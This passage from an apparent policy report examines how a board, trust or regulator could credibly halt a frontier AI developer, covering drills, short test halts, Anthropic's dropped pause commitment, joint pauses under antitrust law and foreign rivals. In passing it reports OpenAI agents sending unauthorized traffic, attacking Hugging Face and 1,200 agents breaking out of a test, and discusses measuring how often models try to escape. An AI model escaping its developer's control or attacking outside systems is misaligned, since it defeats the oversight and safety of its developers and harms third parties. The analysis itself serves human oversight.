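The drill should start with raw evidence instead of a finished report. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic from its agents in May 2026, but nobody understood the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July. A drill that begins with a clear warning from an evaluator would not test whether staff can recognize a problem from evidence like this, which took two months in OpenAI's case.

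The people who would sign the order also have to take part in the drill. They could receive an ambiguous test result and 72 hours to decide, while others play an angry investor, a worried hospital manager and a minister who wants the model back. A board that cannot order a halt in these conditions is unlikely to order a real one. Ordering one in a drill will not prove that the board would do so in a real case, since its members lose nothing in a drill. Swiss officials rehearsed the resolution of Credit Suisse with their foreign counterparts but chose something else when the crisis came.

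Short real halts are a stronger test of the systems. The holder could withdraw the newest model for an hour every three months. For the invented developer, whose newest model brings in about 40% of its income, each halt would cost at most $3.3 million. Essential users should get notice of the first few halts, so that a faulty fallback does not hurt anyone. Later ones could come without warning.

An hour's halt would reveal little about how staff or lenders would react to a longer one, because everyone would know it was about to end. It might still make a longer halt easier to order. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that bank supervisors use their mild powers constantly and their strongest ones very rarely. A holder that regularly delays releases or demands repairs will get some practice at disappointing the company and learn who complains.

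Someone independent should publish the results. The Government Accountability Office warned in 2016 that secrecy about banks' plans could undermine public and market confidence in them, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations* (2016). An AI developer could publish who decides, when it last ran a drill, how long each step took and how much cash is available. It should keep private the names of key researchers, which a rival could use, and the details of its security, which an attacker could use.

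### Signs that outsiders believe in the power

People who expect a halt will try to protect themselves against it in their contracts. A lender might charge more interest, an insurer might exclude halts from a policy that covers lost business, and a senior researcher might ask what happens to her shares if the company is halted. If the people negotiating with the company never raise the subject, they may not expect the power to be used.

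Suppose a bank lends the developer $10 billion and would lose a fifth of it in a halt. If the bank thinks there is a 5% chance of a halt each year, it should charge an extra percentage point of interest, or $100 million a year. If it charges only a tenth of that, it is acting as if the chance were 0.5%.

A low price is hard to interpret, though. The lender may think the holder would never act, or it may trust the developer not to give the holder a reason to act. The price's response to bad news helps to distinguish the two. If the price of insuring against a halt jumps after an evaluator publishes a serious finding, investors probably believe the holder would use the power, but if it hardly moves, they may expect the holder to give way. Investors can still be wrong, as they were about Credit Suisse.

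A designer should be careful about encouraging insurance that pays the owners. If a policy covered most of their $80 billion loss, they would have much less reason to buy the $5 billion safeguard. Insurance that pays customers or staff does not have this drawback.

### How to recognize a plan that exists only on paper

Some warning signs are visible from the document itself, while others appear only when someone tries to use it.

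- The developer assumes that staff, customers and suppliers will cooperate. This was one of the regulators' main complaints about the banks in 2014.
- The list of findings that could lead to a halt is so narrow that no real model would ever meet it.
- The people named in the plan have left, or the fallback model has been retired.
- Only the compliance department has read it. A director who receives a call at night should be able to find the first ten steps in a minute or two.
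- The same cash appears twice, once as the reserve for a halt and again as money for new chips.
- Every drill succeeds, and everyone knew the date in advance.
- Managers can dismiss the reviewer or decide the reviewer's pay.
- The company has never changed a contract, a system or a release because of the plan. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, and that number is more informative than the number of halts. If it is still zero after several years and several new models, the company is probably writing the plan for its reviewers.

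## Halting one developer while its rivals continue

A cash reserve and a tested plan can keep a halted developer in business for 90 days, but they don't slow its rivals. Bank regulators rarely face this problem, because when they close a bank, its customers move to other banks under the same supervisors, and the public loses little if a competitor grows. But a halted AI developer may lose its lead for good, perhaps to a less careful company or to another country. Whoever holds the power to halt may therefore decide not to use it, even if they care only about safety.

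### What a lost lead costs

In the earlier invented example, halting a developer removes a 2% chance of a $5 trillion loss and has a direct cost of $60 billion. Suppose the halt also puts a less careful rival in the lead, and this adds one percentage point to the chance that the rival causes the same loss. The halt then avoids only $50 billion of expected harm, which is less than its direct cost, so the holder would not order it even if no employee or supplier reacted.

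A holder who ignored money would still order that halt, because it cuts the danger in half. This holder would refuse only if the rival's extra risk exceeded two percentage points. The claim that a halt would make the world less safe is therefore a strong one, since it means that losing the lead would add more danger than the halt removes, even though the evaluator has found a serious flaw in the developer's own model. Developers have an obvious reason to believe it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, but they cannot all be the most careful.

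The faster AI progresses, the further a halted developer falls behind. Felstead cites an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, a developer that stood still for 90 days would end up behind its rivals by a factor of about 1.7. It could fall further behind if it also had to stop using its newest model for research while its rivals kept using theirs.

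A short pause need not ruin a developer, though. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, which made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI had presumably done most of the training before the pause, so the case is a poor guide to the effects of a long halt.

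### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to stop even if its rivals did not. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out safety levels with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

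Version 3.0 removed the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- Governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness ahead of safety.
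- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company gave up the promise before keeping it had caused any of this harm.

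Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay development depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has a very capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will delay until it does at least as well. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances too.

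The first condition may rarely apply, because Anthropic would need to know what its rivals had not yet released. The second fails if a single leading competitor is careless.

Critics reply that a promise is little use if its maker drops it when it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that Anthropic would ever pause under the policy fell from about a third to 2%, and Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it weakened the policy. The timing suggests a financial motive but doesn't prove one, because Anthropic's rivals were also getting stronger over the same period.

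Defenders point out that the policy always let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of deceit, but it also means the promise was weak. This is time inconsistency in a company's own policy, and the remedy is to change who can revise it. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust. If the charter had required the trust's consent, the company would have had to persuade people who own no shares in it.

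### How other developers word their promises

Other developers, like Anthropic, made their promises depend on rivals. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards slip across the industry. The wording differs among the policies that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published in 2025.

| Policy | Promise to stop or hold back | What a rival's conduct can change |
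|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | The company may revise the promise if others do not match it |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Delay a very capable model in the circumstances above | The duty can end with the lead |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Halt development at the highest risk level until suitable safeguards are defined | The company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
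| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Release a model that reaches a danger threshold only after internal approval of its safety case | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |
| Meta, 2025 | Stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, if it cannot reduce the risk | A rival's similar model may mean that Meta's is no longer unique |

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully drafted. The company said it would relax its safeguards only after confirming that the danger had really changed and announcing the adjustment, and that it would still keep them more protective than the rival's. But one careless release could still loosen the rules at several companies, and each adjustment could then justify the next. A better clause would let an outside evaluator decide whether the rival's release had made the safeguard pointless.

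### Why sharing a flaw protects developers

*Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) explains why firms may prefer to get into trouble together. In its model, two banks choose whether to lend to the same industry or to different ones. If only one fails, the other can buy it and run it well, so the regulator doesn't need to step in. If both fail, the only buyers left are outsiders who would run the banks badly, so the regulator's best choice is to rescue them. Each bank can therefore gain by making the same loans as the other, although this makes a joint failure more likely. The chance to buy a failed rival cheaply gives banks a reason to lend differently. In the model, small banks have a stronger incentive to copy than large ones.

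For AI developers, permission to keep operating is the equivalent of a rescue. If every company's model has the same dangerous flaw, halting them all would leave customers with no rival to turn to, so the holder of the power to halt will hesitate to use it on all of them.

Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and copy one another's methods, so the flaws they share are probably not deliberate. But a company that expects to escape a halt because its rivals have the same flaw has less reason to pay for a safeguard they lack.

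### Halting only the worst

Philippon and Wang (2023), in *Let the Worst One Fail*, accept that a government will support the banking system in a crisis whatever it has promised, but argue that it can still choose which banks to support. If it supports the best performers and closes or merges the worst, each bank has a reason to avoid coming last. The threat is credible because the government can carry it out without letting the whole system fail.

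Suppose three AI developers each face the earlier choice about a $5 billion safeguard, with the same 25% chance of a dangerous finding and the same $80 billion loss to the owners from a halt. If the flaw is found, every developer without the safeguard has it. Customers can manage without one developer but not without all three, so the holder halts only the one with the worst test score. If several share the flaw, each is equally likely to score worst.

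| Rivals that have the safeguard | Cost of buying it, in billions | Expected cost of not buying it, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 6.7 |
| One | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 20 |

Each developer does better by buying the safeguard, whatever the others do. If the holder could only halt every flawed developer or none, three developers without the safeguard would be safe from a halt, and none of them would gain by buying it alone.

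The rule also weakens the worry about a less careful rival, because the halted company's customers go to developers that scored better. But if nobody has bought the safeguard when the flaw comes to light, two developers keep running with the flaw. And if the safeguard cost $8 billion, three developers without it would have no reason to buy it first, since going without would cost each only $6.7 billion.

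### Can anyone rank developers by safety?

The example assumes that a developer with the safeguard never comes last. Suppose instead that in the 25% of cases where something alarming turns up, the evaluator has only a noisy test score for each developer. A developer whose two rivals lack the safeguard would then buy it only if it cut the developer's chance of coming last from one in three to one in twelve or less. If both rivals had the safeguard, the third developer would buy it only if going without it raised its chance of coming last to at least 58%.

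Chance errors are fairly easy to fix with more test runs. Suppose one model tries to escape in 3% of runs and another in 2%. In a test of 200 runs each, the worse model would look better about a fifth of the time. With 2,000 runs each, this would happen about 2% of the time.

Deciding what to measure is much harder. A developer might be the best at preventing cyberattacks and the worst at stopping its models from escaping. If the ranking counted reported incidents, the company that looked hardest for them could rank last. Written policies are easier to compare, but they can change quickly. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's policy the highest score of the 12 they assessed, and within months the company had removed its promise to pause.

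Ranking developers therefore seems workable for one well-defined danger, using a test they have not seen. A ranking of overall safety would not be reliable enough to decide which company to halt. The holder of the power needs only to identify the worst performer, which is easier than ranking them all, and could decline to choose when the bottom two scores are close.

### Proposals to pause together

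If all the leading developers stopped at once, none would fall behind the others. In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later approached 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to pause immediately. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, although Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with calls to slow down, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. The list is modest evidence that some senior staff would accept a halt, but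 a researcher who supports a joint pause might still leave a company that had to stop alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
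2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

According to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluator arrangement. But Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. The evaluators would supply evidence for a halt but could not order one.

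In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. The leader does have the most to gain from a slowdown if every company keeps its position. That is a good reason to let someone else decide, though it does not show that slowing down is wrong.

### The obstacle in competition law

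American law treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest antitrust violations. Courts normally condemn such agreements without asking whether they had a good purpose. Felstead explains that a joint pause could count as such an agreement, and that a safety defense might fail even under a more flexible test. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competition on price would endanger the public.

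The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause similar work until the first has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low, but so is the chance that all of them stop. A binding agreement would be more effective but much riskier. Having each developer sign a separate contract with the same auditor falls in between. The notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause reliable would also help to prove that the companies had an agreement.

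On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint almost entirely from public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk.

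The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller takes a middle position in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing routes leave more room for safety work than people arguing over a waiver suggest.

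A halt order avoids most of this difficulty. Felstead points out that developers would not be conspiring if they obeyed a statute that required each of them to stop when its model crossed a set threshold. A regulator of the whole domestic industry could also order the same halt at every company with the same flaw. A board or a trust can stop only its own developer, so the argument that rivals will continue will always weigh more heavily on its decision than on a regulator's.

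### Rivals in other countries

A domestic order would leave foreign developers free to continue. After a summit with China in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Donald Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, said the two had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details. Neither government has publicly committed to stopping a developer. A government that halted a company could still use the incident channel to tell the other what it had found and ask it to check its own developers for the same flaw.

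AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation, before any international agreement, may be good. The case for this depends partly on how far ahead American developers are.

### Why halting one developer can still be worthwhile

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale in early December. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A 30-day halt of all the leading American developers would use up about a third of the three-month lead, and a 90-day halt would use up all of it. These estimates leave out unreleased models, so whoever holds the power to halt would need to ask what each developer has in reserve.

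American developers' models also differ in how well they do certain kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, Anthropic reported in November that its Fable 5.2 matched a human professional on 41.3% of projects, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since released a newer model, so the gap may have narrowed. A developer with that large a lead could probably halt for several weeks without losing it, while one level with its rivals might fall behind.

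The argument about rivals is also weaker for some dangers than for others. If a model helps amateurs write malicious code and five competing models do too, stopping one achieves little. But if a model is trying to escape from its developer's computers, stopping it removes that danger whatever the rivals do. The 1,200 agents that broke out of OpenAI's test belonged to OpenAI, and no other company could have switched them off.

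A holder who worries that the developer will lose its lead can start with a short halt and immediately publish the evidence of the flaw that prompted it. Rivals would then have to say whether their own models had the same flaw, and a regulator could ask an evaluator to check. If they had it and refused to act, the holder could consider that refusal before extending the halt. The developer would have lost a few weeks, but the holder would have evidence about the rivals and wouldn't have to guess.

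Joint pauses also depend on the power to halt a single developer. Before a company agrees to pause alongside a rival, it will want to know that someone can make the rival's managers comply. If no board or regulator can halt a developer against its managers' wishes, the developer will keep its promise to pause only as long as those managers want to.
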